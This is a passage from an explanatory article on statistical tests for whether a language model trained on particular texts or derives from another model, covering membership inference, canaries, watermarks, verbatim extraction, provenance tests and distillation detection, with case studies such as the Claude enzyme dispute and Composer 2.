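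Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge the problem with WikiMIA but use it because few alternatives exist for closed models. Their text-only test reaches an AUC of up to 0.64 on WikiMIA for the versions of GPT-3.5 they tried. They also built a harder benchmark that compares old and new versions of the same Wikipedia summary. This removes the difference in topic, but the new version can still contain facts that are newer than the model.

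The problem persists in *G-Drift MIA*, by Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), which describes a test for someone with full access to the weights. The test takes one gradient step that makes a text less probable, then measures how much the model's internal values change. To get members, the researchers fine-tuned models on questions with correct answers until the models strongly memorised them. Some of the non-members are correct answers about later events, and others are plausible wrong answers. But a model will usually assign a lower probability to a wrong capital for France than to Paris, even if neither answer was in its fine-tuning data, so a high score on this test could reflect the difference between true and false statements.

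A test that is right slightly more often than chance on every text can also have a respectable average score, yet never identify any single text with confidence. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2021 that researchers should report how many members a test catches when it wrongly flags very few non-members, for instance one in a thousand. Most earlier tests did badly by that measure.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, removed the difference in dates between members and non-members and set up conditions that favoured the tester. They trained more than 4,000 models in the style of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with 10 million to about 1 billion weights. They trained each one on a random half of a pool of web text, so chance alone decided which texts were members. They then ran LiRA, usually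 with 128 reference models.

The attack beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model trained in the usual way, with one pass over the data and about 20 tokens per weight. The AUC was 0.683 for a model with 140 million weights, where doubling the number of reference models to 256 hardly changed it, and only 0.553 for the largest model. Repeating the training data raised the AUC more than adding reference models. When the researchers trained a small model with two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

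### The comparison that an outsider can't make

A plaintiff suing a commercial developer cannot train 128 versions of its model. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this makes the tests unsound as proof, however well they score.

They imagine that a developer has collected a text $x$ and tosses a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. To accuse the developer, an author has to show that her test would rarely flag $x$ if the coin had come up "delete". That is the false-positive rate, and for a training set $D$ it is

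$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D \setminus \{x\})}\big[\text{the test flags } x \text{ on model } f\big]$$

This formula keeps the text fixed and varies the model, because training involves random choices. An outsider has only one model, so can vary only the text. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, half of the models trained without $x$ happen to have a very low loss on it, and all of them have a high loss on every other non-member. The true false-positive rate for $x$ is then 50%, but running the test on other non-members would give an estimate of zero.

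People have tried three ways around this. The most common is to use texts written after the model's training ended, but this brings back the difference in dates. A more careful version compares texts published just before the cut-off with texts published just after it. These texts look alike, but the developer may have crawled the website they came from a year earlier, in which case none of the supposed members were in the data. This version also can't help the author of a book published long before the cut-off.

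The third idea is to compare a published text with the author's unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publication changes the rest of the web. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen Leo Osborne. If a developer removed every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data, the model would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the same text with "Leo Osborne" in it, because it trained on encyclopedia pages, reviews and fan sites about Harry Potter. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarise a book is poor evidence that the book was in the data, although some authors cited this ability when they sued OpenAI.

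The Lindqvist case has the same problem. The blog post that accused her was not in the training data, but a fact-checking article that quoted the accusation was. A loss-based test might well flag the post as training data because of that quotation.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, try to rescue statistical guarantees by judging texts as a set. They score each candidate, count how many of $n$ known non-members look at least as much like members, and turn the count into a p-value, which should be small only rarely for a non-member:

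$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of known non-members that score at least as member-like}}{n+1}$$

A standard procedure then picks a cut-off so that, on average, no more than a chosen share of the flagged texts were flagged wrongly. On WikiMIA, with a target of 5%, the actual share was 4.94%.

The guarantee holds only if the known non-members resemble the non-members among the candidates. Researchers can arrange this in a benchmark by drawing both from one pool. A newspaper can't do this if it tests its articles from 2015 and uses this year's articles as known non-members. The 2015 articles may all look like members, even if none are, because the web is full of other pages about the same events. The procedure controls errors due to chance, but not errors due to this kind of mismatch, which Zhang and colleagues were objecting to.

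### A model and its twin

The objection does not apply to a fully open model, because anyone with enough computing power can train the missing comparison model. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) did so in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, using OLMo 2 1B, a model from Ai2 with about a billion weights. Ai2 trained it on 4 trillion tokens in a first stage, then on 50 billion in a "mid-training" stage. Ai2 has released the data, the order in which the model trained on it, and the finished model.

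The researchers assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages, and StackExchange questions and answers. The two documents in a pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths, and were about equally probable under the model before mid-training. The researchers randomly chose one document from each pair to include in the training data. They then reran the whole mid-training stage, replacing 0.135% of the original tokens with the chosen documents.

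Ai2's own model served as the twin. It had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the replaced passages. For each document $d$, the researchers computed the gain, meaning how much more probable it was under their model than under the twin, and compared the gains within each pair:

$$\tau(d) = L_{\text{rerun}}(d) - L_{\text{twin}}(d), \qquad \text{effect} = \tau(d_{\text{in}}) - \tau(d_{\text{out}})$$

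The main results come from 4,832 of the pairs. In each of these, the inserted document was inserted only once, and a search of Ai2's data had found no earlier copy of either document, nor any passage of 40 or more words from either one.

Training on a document once leaves a trace in this model. One exposure raised the average log-probability by 0.0221 per token, making each token about 2.2% more probable on average. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85% of pairs.

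The trace was still too small to identify most documents. With the twin as reference model, the AUC was 0.767. But when Banaei and colleagues set the threshold so that the test wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, it identified only 3.8% of members. Some non-members gained more probability than most members did, so a threshold high enough to exclude nearly all non-members also excluded nearly all members.

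Non-members gained because the model had trained on similar documents. ArXiv papers that the researchers never inserted still gained 0.0421 per token on average, since the training data included thousands of other arXiv papers. Including a paper itself added another 0.0232, about half as much. An author who compares her paper's score under two models, without a matched paper that was left out of training, will mostly measure how much similar material the developer used.

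Better statistics improved detection somewhat. Adjusting each score for the noise in its own tokens raised the share of members caught from 3.8% to 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each document type instead raised it to 16.5%, and doing both raised it to 31.4%. Detection worked best on short, formulaic StackExchange posts, at 52% with a separate threshold alone, but reached only 5.5% on full arXiv papers.

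The choice of reference model mattered more. Without a reference model, the AUC was 0.519 for the loss, 0.527 for Min-K%, and 0.566 for the best score of this kind. Using the model from just before mid-training as the reference gave 0.603. Using a second Ai2 run, with the same data in a different random order, gave 0.745, nearly as good as the twin. Outsiders would need the developer's data and recipe to train a similar model.

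Individual arXiv papers were much easier to detect when they were inserted several times. The average effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies.

| Copies of the paper | Average effect per token | Members caught, with 1% of non-members wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

The percentages for two or more copies are rough, because each is based on about 100 pairs and the threshold depends on only one or two non-members. They still suggest that a novel with many pirated copies on the web is easier to test for than an obscure one, unless the developer removed the duplicates.

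The trace also faded during training. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the stage's 23,852 steps kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. Documents inserted late kept more of their effect, but it was smaller to begin with, because each step changes the model less towards the end of the stage. These differences almost cancelled out, so early and late documents were about equally detectable in the finished model.

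Banaei and colleagues also put both models through Ai2's full post-training, which turns a model into an assistant, and 89% of the average effect remained. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, and the documents that stood out after post-training were often different from those that had stood out before.

The test can also be weaker when an author's copy of a text differs from the copy used in training. When the researchers trained on a paper's source file and tested with text taken from its PDF, the measured effect fell to about a third. A novelist who tests her manuscript against a model trained on a badly scanned copy may lose much of the evidence in the same way.

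The experiment used a small model and a short stage of training. We can't tell from it whether a book that a large commercial model trained on once, early in its first stage, might leave a fainter or a stronger trace. But Banaei and colleagues had access to log-probabilities and a nearly perfect comparison model, which gave them much better evidence than any book's author is likely to get.

### What a flag is worth

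Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 texts, of which 100 (1%) were in the training data. A test that catches 3.8% of training texts, with a false-positive rate of 1%, would correctly flag about 4 of those 100. It would also wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900, so only about 4 of the roughly 103 flagged texts would have been in the training data.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of the candidates are members, and the test flags a share $T$ of members and $F$ of non-members, the share of flags that are correct is

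$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

With $\pi$ at 1%, a flagged text has a 3.7% chance of being a member. If half the candidates were members, the chance would be about 79%. A flag multiplies the odds of membership by $T/F$, here 3.8. It therefore can't make a case by itself, but it can add a little to one that is already strong on other grounds, such as a dataset list that names the author's website.

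Pooling many texts works far better. The effect in a single pair varies a great deal, but its average is reliably positive, and the noise shrinks as the number of pairs grows. Within pairs, the average effect was 0.71 times its standard deviation. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a standard formula gives

$$m \approx \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{0.71}\right)^2 \approx 12.3$$

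so 13 pairs are enough. With Ai2's second run as the reference, 14 would do, and with the model from before mid-training, 87. Banaei and colleagues conclude that the question "was this collection in the data?" is often answerable where "was this document?" is not.

The figure of 13 applies only when a coin toss could have swapped the two texts in each pair, and adding more material doesn't make up for a bad match. When researchers used the test to compare 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, none of which the model had trained on, it wrongly classified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. For each published article, a newspaper would need a very similar one that the developer had no chance to collect, and newspapers don't normally keep such articles.

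### Marks planted beforehand

A writer can set up a randomized test before she publishes. The simplest way is to plant a canary, a string hidden in the text. She makes a list of 1,000 strings, draws one at random, and puts it in her web page where a crawler will pick it up but readers won't notice it. After the developer releases a model, the writer computes the log-probability it assigns to each of the 1,000 strings and checks where hers ranks.

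If hers comes first, the p-value is 0.001. The reasoning needs no assumptions about how the model works. A model that never trained on the string can't depend on which one she drew. Some string has to come first on the list, and hers had one chance in 1,000 of being that string. More generally, if she decides in advance to accuse the developer whenever her string is among the top $k$ of $N$, then

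$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{N}$$

as Zhang and colleagues prove. The other 999 strings take the place of the missing comparison model. Their own example is a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to every article.

The draw must be random, and the writer must be able to prove later that she made it before the model existed, for instance by depositing the list and the chosen string with a notary. The string must also be meaningless, because other people might write about a striking phrase, and the Harry Potter problem would return. She also needs log-probabilities or some other way to rank the strings, which many closed services don't provide.

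A canary test is more likely to miss real copying than to indicate copying that didn't happen. Developers strip hidden text from web pages and filter out gibberish, so the canary string may be removed while the article stays in the training data. A single exposure may also be too weak to make the string rank first. Banaei and colleagues inserted some artificial texts, including random tokens, and found that their scores were unstable across training runs. Putting the same string on many pages strengthens the trace but makes it easier for deduplication software to find.

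A site can instead give each page its own canary from its own list and pool the results. If the model trained on none of them, each canary has an even chance of ranking in the top half of its list. The chance that at least 17 out of 20 do so is about 0.0013, so a site can have strong evidence even if no single canary ranks near the top. The site has to decide beforehand what will count as evidence, because if it tries dozens of models and rules and reports the best result, it will eventually find a seemingly strong one by chance.

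Matthieu Meeus and others have proposed similar marks called "copyright traps". Zhang and colleagues note that Meeus's group did not use a rank test or show how to bound the false-positive rate.

A watermark is spread throughout the text. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the program that writes or rewrites the text slightly favours the green ones. A model that trains on enough of this text learns the same preference. The owner can then count the green words in the model's output and calculate how unlikely that count would be by chance. Zhang and colleagues report that owners can detect the preference even if only 5% of the training text is watermarked. The method suits a company that publishes machine-written product descriptions, but a novelist is unlikely to let a program change her words. Neither canaries nor watermarks help with books that have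 already been published without them.

### Getting the text back out

The best evidence that an older book was in the training data is that the model can reproduce long passages of it verbatim. Suppose a model not trained on a passage could guess each next token correctly half the time, which is a very generous assumption for fiction. Its chance of producing 50 correct tokens in a row would be $2^{-50}$, or about one in $10^{15}$. Zhang and colleagues accept long verbatim extraction as sound evidence for this reason, although their formal argument for it is only partial. The usual rules of thumb are that the text should be at least about 50 tokens long and hard to predict, and that the prompt should be too short to reveal it.

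Researchers have met this standard with whole books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial systems on fourteen books, in most cases starting from the book's opening words. The researchers recovered *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. Most attempts produced part of the first chapter and then diverged from the original. The researchers ran most of their experiments only once per book, so their results are a loose lower limit on how much these systems had memorised. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on some of an author's books makes it reproduce verbatim passages from others.

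If a model does not reproduce a book, the book's author learns almost nothing about whether the model was trained on it. The developer may block long quotations, the prompt may be wrong, or the model may have been trained on the book without memorising it. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how well their membership test worked on it, so one is a poor substitute for the other.

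A successful extraction shows that the words were in the training data, but not where they came from. The source could have been a bought copy, a pirate library or a fan site. For a famous paragraph, quotations scattered across the web would be enough. Such quotations could hardly account for a complete novel, but even then the model's output can't show who supplied the file. If the chatbot can search the web, the tester has to switch that off, because otherwise the chatbot may be copying from a page it has just opened.

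### The dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery

A dispute in 2026 shows how much these tests can reveal about a closed model. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that the company's AI had found a pattern in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 Claude agents had searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They flagged a known type of enzyme next to a partner gene and a long row of repeats, a layout similar to the one behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

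Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published its results, but it had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre told the *New York Times* he worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them.

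Mestre later told CNN that the two results were "essentially the same finding", according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He had kept drafts of his dissertation on a private Claude account, but he did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and said he could not show that the company had used it. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human guidance than Anthropic suggested.

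The similarity of the findings is weak evidence about training data, because the agents were searching a database that contained the viral DNA, and two careful readers of the same sequence should notice the same repeats. A useful membership test would check whether Mestre's own sentences were in the training data.

A test based on log-probabilities would be hard to interpret. Even if Anthropic supplied them, there is no known version of Claude that was trained without the drafts but is otherwise identical, so there is nothing to compare them with. The drafts also closely resemble other work. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the *Times* that many people in the field knew about these systems. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests frequently flag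 data that was not in the training set but resembles data that was. A published paper on similar enzymes could therefore make Mestre's unpublished draft look like training data. He could compare the drafts he gave to Claude with drafts he never uploaded, but he didn't choose at random which to upload, so the two groups may differ in polish or subject.

Successful extraction would be stronger evidence here than for a famous novel, because nobody had reviewed or quoted the dissertation. If Claude continued one of its paragraphs word for word, there would be few innocent explanations. The tester would have to use a fresh account with no access to Mestre's earlier conversations, and a version of Claude trained before any of the text became public. A failure to continue the paragraph would not clear Anthropic, since models can't recite most of the texts they were trained on.

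The team also had a private nickname for the enzymes, "jumbotrons". If a model had used the name unprompted before the *Times* printed it, that would have suggested the model was trained on the team's unpublished work. But the team did not draw the name at random from a list, and somebody else could have thought of the same joke because the enzymes occur in what biologists call jumbo phages. A random string in each draft would have allowed a proper test. Other laboratories that share unpublished work with a chatbot could add one with little effort.

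Anthropic can check its denial much more directly than any outsider can, by letting an independent examiner look for passages from the drafts in its training data. A draft also can't have been in that data if Mestre uploaded it after the company finished training the version of Claude that ran the search.

Finding the drafts in the training data would not show that Claude needed them to notice a pattern in the DNA it was analysing. Mestre thinks it more likely that a scientist's prior knowledge steered the search, which no search of the training data can test. Anthropic's technical report, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, describes a first phase that ran "without human intervention" and a second in which "the authors directed the analysis". If a scientist's knowledge did steer the search, the evidence would be in the opening prompt and the agents' logs.

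## Testing which model another model came from

The developer in the Lindqvist case trained its chatbot on conversations that another company's model had written. It disclosed this, but a less honest developer could have left it off the list. A company could also download an open-weight model, train it a little further and release the result as its own work. In both cases the new model derives from another one, but the two methods leave different traces.

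### Copied weights and copied words

A developer who fine-tunes another model starts with an exact copy of its weights, and most of them stay close to their original values. The new model also keeps many small quirks that nobody had a reason to change, such as which word it produces after an odd phrase. Two models trained separately start from different random numbers, so a weight in one has no particular relation to the weight in the same position in the other. Anyone who has both sets of weights can therefore test whether one model came from the other by comparing them directly. Testing is harder when outsiders can only send prompts to a model.

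In distillation, the student model receives only the teacher model's text. The two may differ in size and design, so comparing their weights doesn't help. But training on the teacher's answers leaves a trace by raising the probability the student assigns to the teacher's wording. A book in the training data leaves the same kind of trace, and researchers look for it with similar methods.

### Comparing next words

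Suppose a start-up says it trained its online chatbot's model from scratch, but another company suspects that the model is a fine-tuned copy of its own. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for such cases that needs only prompts and replies.

1. The tester draws a few thousand short random prompts and avoids any with an obvious continuation. "To be or not to" is useless, because almost every model will continue with "be".
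2. The tester gives each prompt to the suspect, to the suspected parent and to a set of control models that are clearly not the suspect's ancestors, and records the first token that each one produces.
3. The tester computes how often the suspect's token matches the parent's, and how often it matches each control's.
4. For each control, a statistical test checks whether the parent's match rate is higher by more than chance would explain. The tester concludes that the suspect descends from the parent only if the parent beats every control, after a correction for running several tests at once.

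For a parent $f$, a suspect $g$ and $T$ prompts, the match rate is

$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_j) = g(x_j)\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the suspect matches the parent on 50% of 3,000 prompts and the closest control on 45%, the gap is about 3.9 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.00005.

This p-value is the chance of seeing a gap this large if the parent were no more similar to the suspect than the control is. But the company wants to know how likely the gap would be if the start-up had trained its model from scratch. Two models can be unusually similar even when neither came from the other, and adding prompts doesn't rule this out.

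Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with up to 4 billion weights. On the more varied of their two benchmarks, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 increased the share of derived models that the test detected from 56% to 77%. But the share of its positive results that were correct fell from 95% to 92%, because with more prompts it also picked up weaker similarities between unrelated models. With 3,000 prompts, the test detected 80–90% of derived models, and 90–95% of its positive results were correct.

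The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the accusations on the varied benchmark were correct. Two medical models will look suspiciously alike if the tester compares them only with general chatbots.

Shared training data can have the same effect. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, tried the test on two models from Pythia, a family built for research. One had trained on a text collection called the Pile and the other on a version of the Pile without duplicates. Neither descends from the other, yet they produced the same token on 79.8% of prompts. Ten unrelated models matched the first model on 49–65% of prompts, and a fine-tuned copy of it matched on 77.1%. The test would have classified the two separately trained models as related, with a p-value of about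 0.00001.

The prompts in this experiment came from the Pile, which both models were trained on, so random prompts might have produced a smaller overlap. But Nikolić and colleagues also say that similar training data can cause false positives, and commercial developers use many of the same web pages. A control model trained on the same data would help, but probably nobody outside the company has one.

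### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues propose a different test, named after the palimpsest, a parchment scraped clean and reused. Later training partly overwrites earlier training, so a model tends to assign slightly higher probability to texts it trained on recently. If the original developer ranks its training texts by this probability, the ranking correlates faintly with the order in which the model trained on them. A fine-tuned copy inherits this correlation.

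To test a suspect, the developer takes a sample of its own training texts $x_i$, notes the position $t_i$ of each in the training order, and obtains the suspect's log-probability for each text. It then computes

$$\phi = \rho\big(\log p_{\text{suspect}}(x_i) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_i),\; t_i\big)$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. As in membership inference, an unrelated reference model corrects for the difficulty of each text.

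The p-value is exact because developers normally shuffle their data. A training run on five texts, for example, could use any of 120 orders, all equally likely. If the suspect is unrelated to this run, its probabilities can't depend on the order the shuffle produced, so the chance that they rank the five texts in the training order is 1 in 120. With more texts, the developer can reshuffle the order many times and rank the real correlation against those from the reshuffled orders, just as a writer ranks her canary against the other strings she could have drawn.

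Testing the null hypothesis that the suspect is independent of this training run requires no assumptions about the web or about what unrelated models have in common. Even a suspect trained on the same texts will show no correlation beyond chance if its developer shuffled them separately.

The next-word test had confused two Pythia models, but when the second was tested against the training order of the first, it gave a p-value of 0.96, which is no sign of descent. The genuine fine-tuned copy, which had matched less closely on the next-word test, gave a p-value below $10^{-8}$.

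Kuditipudi and colleagues ran the test on 41 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. All but six gave p-values of around $10^{-8}$ or less. The three weakest results came from small models that had become much worse at predicting the original training data, which suggests that heavy fine-tuning can erase the trace while making the model worse. The test also revealed an apparent error in a public training record. According to its documentation, one Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights trained on the Pile with duplicates removed, but its probabilities follow the order of the full version, with a p-value of about $10^{-60}$.

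The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1 when the researchers tested models on their own training data, so the test needs many queries. The researchers estimated that a test would cost about $180 at May 2025 prices for a small OpenAI model. The bigger obstacle is that the tester must know the order in which the original model saw its training data. In practice, the tester must be the model's developer or work with a fully open model. A developer unwilling to publish its data could disclose the order of one part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that others could check the result.

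Some suspect models can't be prompted, such as one behind a social media bot that only posts. The developer can repeat the last part of its own model's training several times on reshuffled data, and check whether the bot's posts are more probable under the original model than under the retrained copies. With tiny models trained on children's stories, 320 tokens of text gave p-values below 0.001. These p-values are approximate, and fine-tuning weakened the test.

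### Shared wrong answers

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to test which model another model came from. The idea is similar to how scholars reconstruct the family tree of a medieval text. They look for errors that copies share, because two scribes are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently.

The tester starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public exam-style benchmark, and keeps 40 to which the source model gives a distinctive wrong answer. The source must give the same wrong answer when the options are reordered, and assign it a much higher probability than any other option. An unrelated model must rarely choose that answer. The tester then asks the suspect model the 40 questions, each with its options in four different orders, and counts how often it picks the source's wrong answer.

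In one example, the source was Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. Its official assistant version gave the same answer as the source on 39 of the 40 selected questions, while a separately trained Qwen model did so on 10. With 40 randomly chosen questions, the counts were closer, at 32 and 21, because any two competent models will agree on many correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. It reached an AUC of 0.967 and caught 87.8% of the related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones. About seven of the 672 unrelated pairs determine that threshold, so the 87.8% is less precise than it looks. In a second experiment, which varied the system prompts and other settings that a chatbot's operator might change, the AUC was 0.995.

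On the 770 pairs, the next-word test had an AUC of only 0.556, barely better than chance. The main cause seems to be the chat format. A chatbot's software wraps each prompt in extra markers, which change the first word of the reply even if the weights are the same. When every model received plain text instead, the next-word test reached 0.988, ahead of Stemma's 0.965, although Stemma still detected more related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate. Outsiders testing a commercial chatbot usually can't remove the chat format, so their results would probably be closer to the lower score.

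Stemma assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade it. The model's developer may know the general method but not the 40 chosen questions, and must not detect those questions or alter the answers. This assumption may not hold for someone hiding a stolen model, because the questions come from a public set and a developer could train the model to answer all of them differently. Zhang and colleagues suggest private questions as a defence, and they warn against using a Stemma score as the only basis for an accusation. One reason for caution is that a company screening 1,000 models, 10 of them copies, would flag about 9 of the copies and about 10 models that were not copies.

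### Nemotron, Qwen and Composer 2

Similarity between models can match their documented descent on average but still be a poor guide to which model a particular one came from. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied Nemotron, a family of models released by the US company NVIDIA. According to the models' documentation, some started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama and some from NVIDIA's own models.

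The researchers work at Cisco and VAIL, and they used a similarity tool from each company. Cisco's tool compares weights, and VAIL's compares how models respond to fixed inputs. For each Nemotron model, the researchers listed the most similar models in a large catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models.

| Documented source of the weights | Qwen share of the most similar models, by weights | Qwen share, by behaviour |
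|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both tools put the three groups in the order that the documentation implies. NVIDIA's own models resemble Qwen more than the catalogue average in behaviour, but not in weights. NVIDIA has documented using Qwen models to generate synthetic training data, which could explain this pattern, but Chang and colleagues say they can't separate that explanation from differences between the two catalogues and tools. They also list shared tokenizers, common training data, similar training goals and tuning for the same benchmarks as possible causes of similar behaviour.

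The Qwen share measured from behaviour ranged from 0 to 54% for models built on Qwen weights and from 1 to 38% for models built on NVIDIA's own weights, so a model with a 20% share could belong to either group.

In March 2026, a leaked model identifier revealed, without any statistical test, that Cursor's commercial model Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi's official account confirmed this on 20 March. It said that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had added further pre-training and a large amount of reinforcement learning, and that it used Kimi K2.5 under "an authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

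The confirmation was stronger evidence than the identifier, because an engineer might have left an old identifier in place by mistake. Nikolić and colleagues expect their similarity test to miss models that have had heavy further training, so such a test might well have missed the link here. Even a successful test would not have shown whether Cursor had permission, which it did, according to Kimi.

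### Identifying a teacher

For distillation, the simplest test is to collect answers from several possible teachers and check which ones the student assigns the highest probability. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that this mostly fails, because some teachers write text that is easy for any model to predict. Their score therefore subtracts a reference model's log-probability from the student's, as in membership inference. The reference is an earlier model from the student's family, so a high score means that the teacher's wording is more probable under the student than under the earlier model.

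To check the method, the researchers trained their own students on answers from three teachers and kept the 19 whose performance improved. The method identified the right teacher from four candidates for every student. Without the earlier model, the same calculation was right for fewer than a third of the students trained on Llama's answers and for none of the others. The correct teacher ranked first after a student had trained on only 32 of its answers. The method also identified the right teacher from ten candidates for seven public models whose developers disclosed training them on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

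The method depends heavily on that written reasoning. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, the method was wrong for all seven models. Many closed services show users only the answer or a summary of the reasoning, so the method is weakest for the models whose owners complain most about distillation. Unusual instructions to the teacher also caused errors. With a prompt that changed Llama's style, the method identified the right teacher for only two of four students.

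Picking a teacher from a list is also easier than deciding whether the real teacher is on it. To decide that, the researchers require the top candidate to beat the runner-up by a minimum margin on two sets of prompts. When they set the margin using other students of the same teacher, the test never named a wrong teacher after the real one was removed from the list. When they used only students of other teachers, it named a wrong teacher in 5 of 19 cases. It also detected only one of the seven students taught by Llama, which had left a weaker trace than the two teachers that wrote out their reasoning.

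### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues then applied the method to three cases of disputed or unknown origin, in what they call a preliminary exploration. The clearest result concerns QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Alibaba released a preview in November 2024 and the final version in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek-R1 came out. Between the preview and the final version, QwQ-32B's wording moved towards R1's far more than towards any other candidate's. The release dates are consistent with R1 having been a source, and the preview is a close reference model.

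Even so, the result doesn't show that Alibaba sent prompts to R1. Other people had published datasets of R1's answers, and one of the seven public models above was trained on such data. Alibaba could have used one of these datasets, or collected R1's answers from web pages without noticing. The two companies may also have trained their models to reason in similar ways, which could have led to similar wording.

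OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview both ranked near the top as possible sources for DeepSeek-R1. The reference model was an older and much smaller DeepSeek model. A lot had changed between that model and R1, including the amount of chatbot text on the web, so a shift towards o1's style could have many causes.

OpenAI's o1 and its later o3 use unusual characters outside the basic keyboard set, and the researchers based an additional test on this. They compared the probability a model assigns to o1's original text with the probability it assigns to the same text with those characters replaced by codes. The gap was between 0.057 and 0.073 in four students trained on o1's answers, and 0.937 in R1, about 13 times the largest of these. Training on o1's answers alone doesn't easily explain why R1's gap is so much bigger than in models known to have trained on them. A plausible alternative explanation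 is the distance between R1 and its reference model. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the study and has accused DeepSeek of distillation.

The result for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, was the strangest, and Rawat and colleagues call their conclusion about it highly uncertain. The best available reference from OpenAI was GPT-2 XL, which is far older, and the top candidates were DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview. Taken literally, this would mean that OpenAI trained on the output of Chinese models. But o1 is a plausible teacher for GPT-OSS, and its score is too low because OpenAI hides its reasoning. If R1 had also learned from o1, a test that couldn't detect this shared teacher might mistake R1 or GPT-OSS for the other's teacher.

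### Watermarks in the teacher's text

A developer who prepares in advance can get much better evidence. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) put a watermark into the weights of a teacher and tested whether it reached a student. Their method works on mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. The researchers secretly chose three experts and trained them to favour a random quarter of the vocabulary. To check a text, they run it through their own copy of the model to see where those experts would have been active, then count the favoured words that follow.

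The researchers used two watermarked teachers, one from the DeepSeek family and one from Ai2's OLMoE. Each teacher wrote 40,000 passages, and they fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on each set. Llama 3 has no experts, but both students picked up the word preference. The detector flagged 81.1% of the DeepSeek student's texts and 79.2% of the OLMoE student's, compared with 91.6% and 95.3% of their teachers' texts.

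This result is convincing because the researchers also trained control students in the same way on unwatermarked text from the same teachers, and the detector flagged only 1.3% and 1.4% of their output. The control students had the same original weights and the same kind of training data, so neither can explain the difference.

te Lintelo and colleagues tried only one student model and one kind of watermark. Paraphrasing also weakens the signal. When another model rewrote the teachers' texts, detection fell to 57.0% for DeepSeek and 34.9% for OLMoE. They did not test a student trained on paraphrased text, which is what a careful copier would probably use. The watermark also made the teachers' text somewhat less natural, raising its perplexity by 13–16%.

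As with verbatim extraction, even a perfect watermark would not show how the developer got the text. For example, a teacher model's customers may lawfully publish its answers, and another company's crawler may then collect them.

### The distillation allegations of 2026

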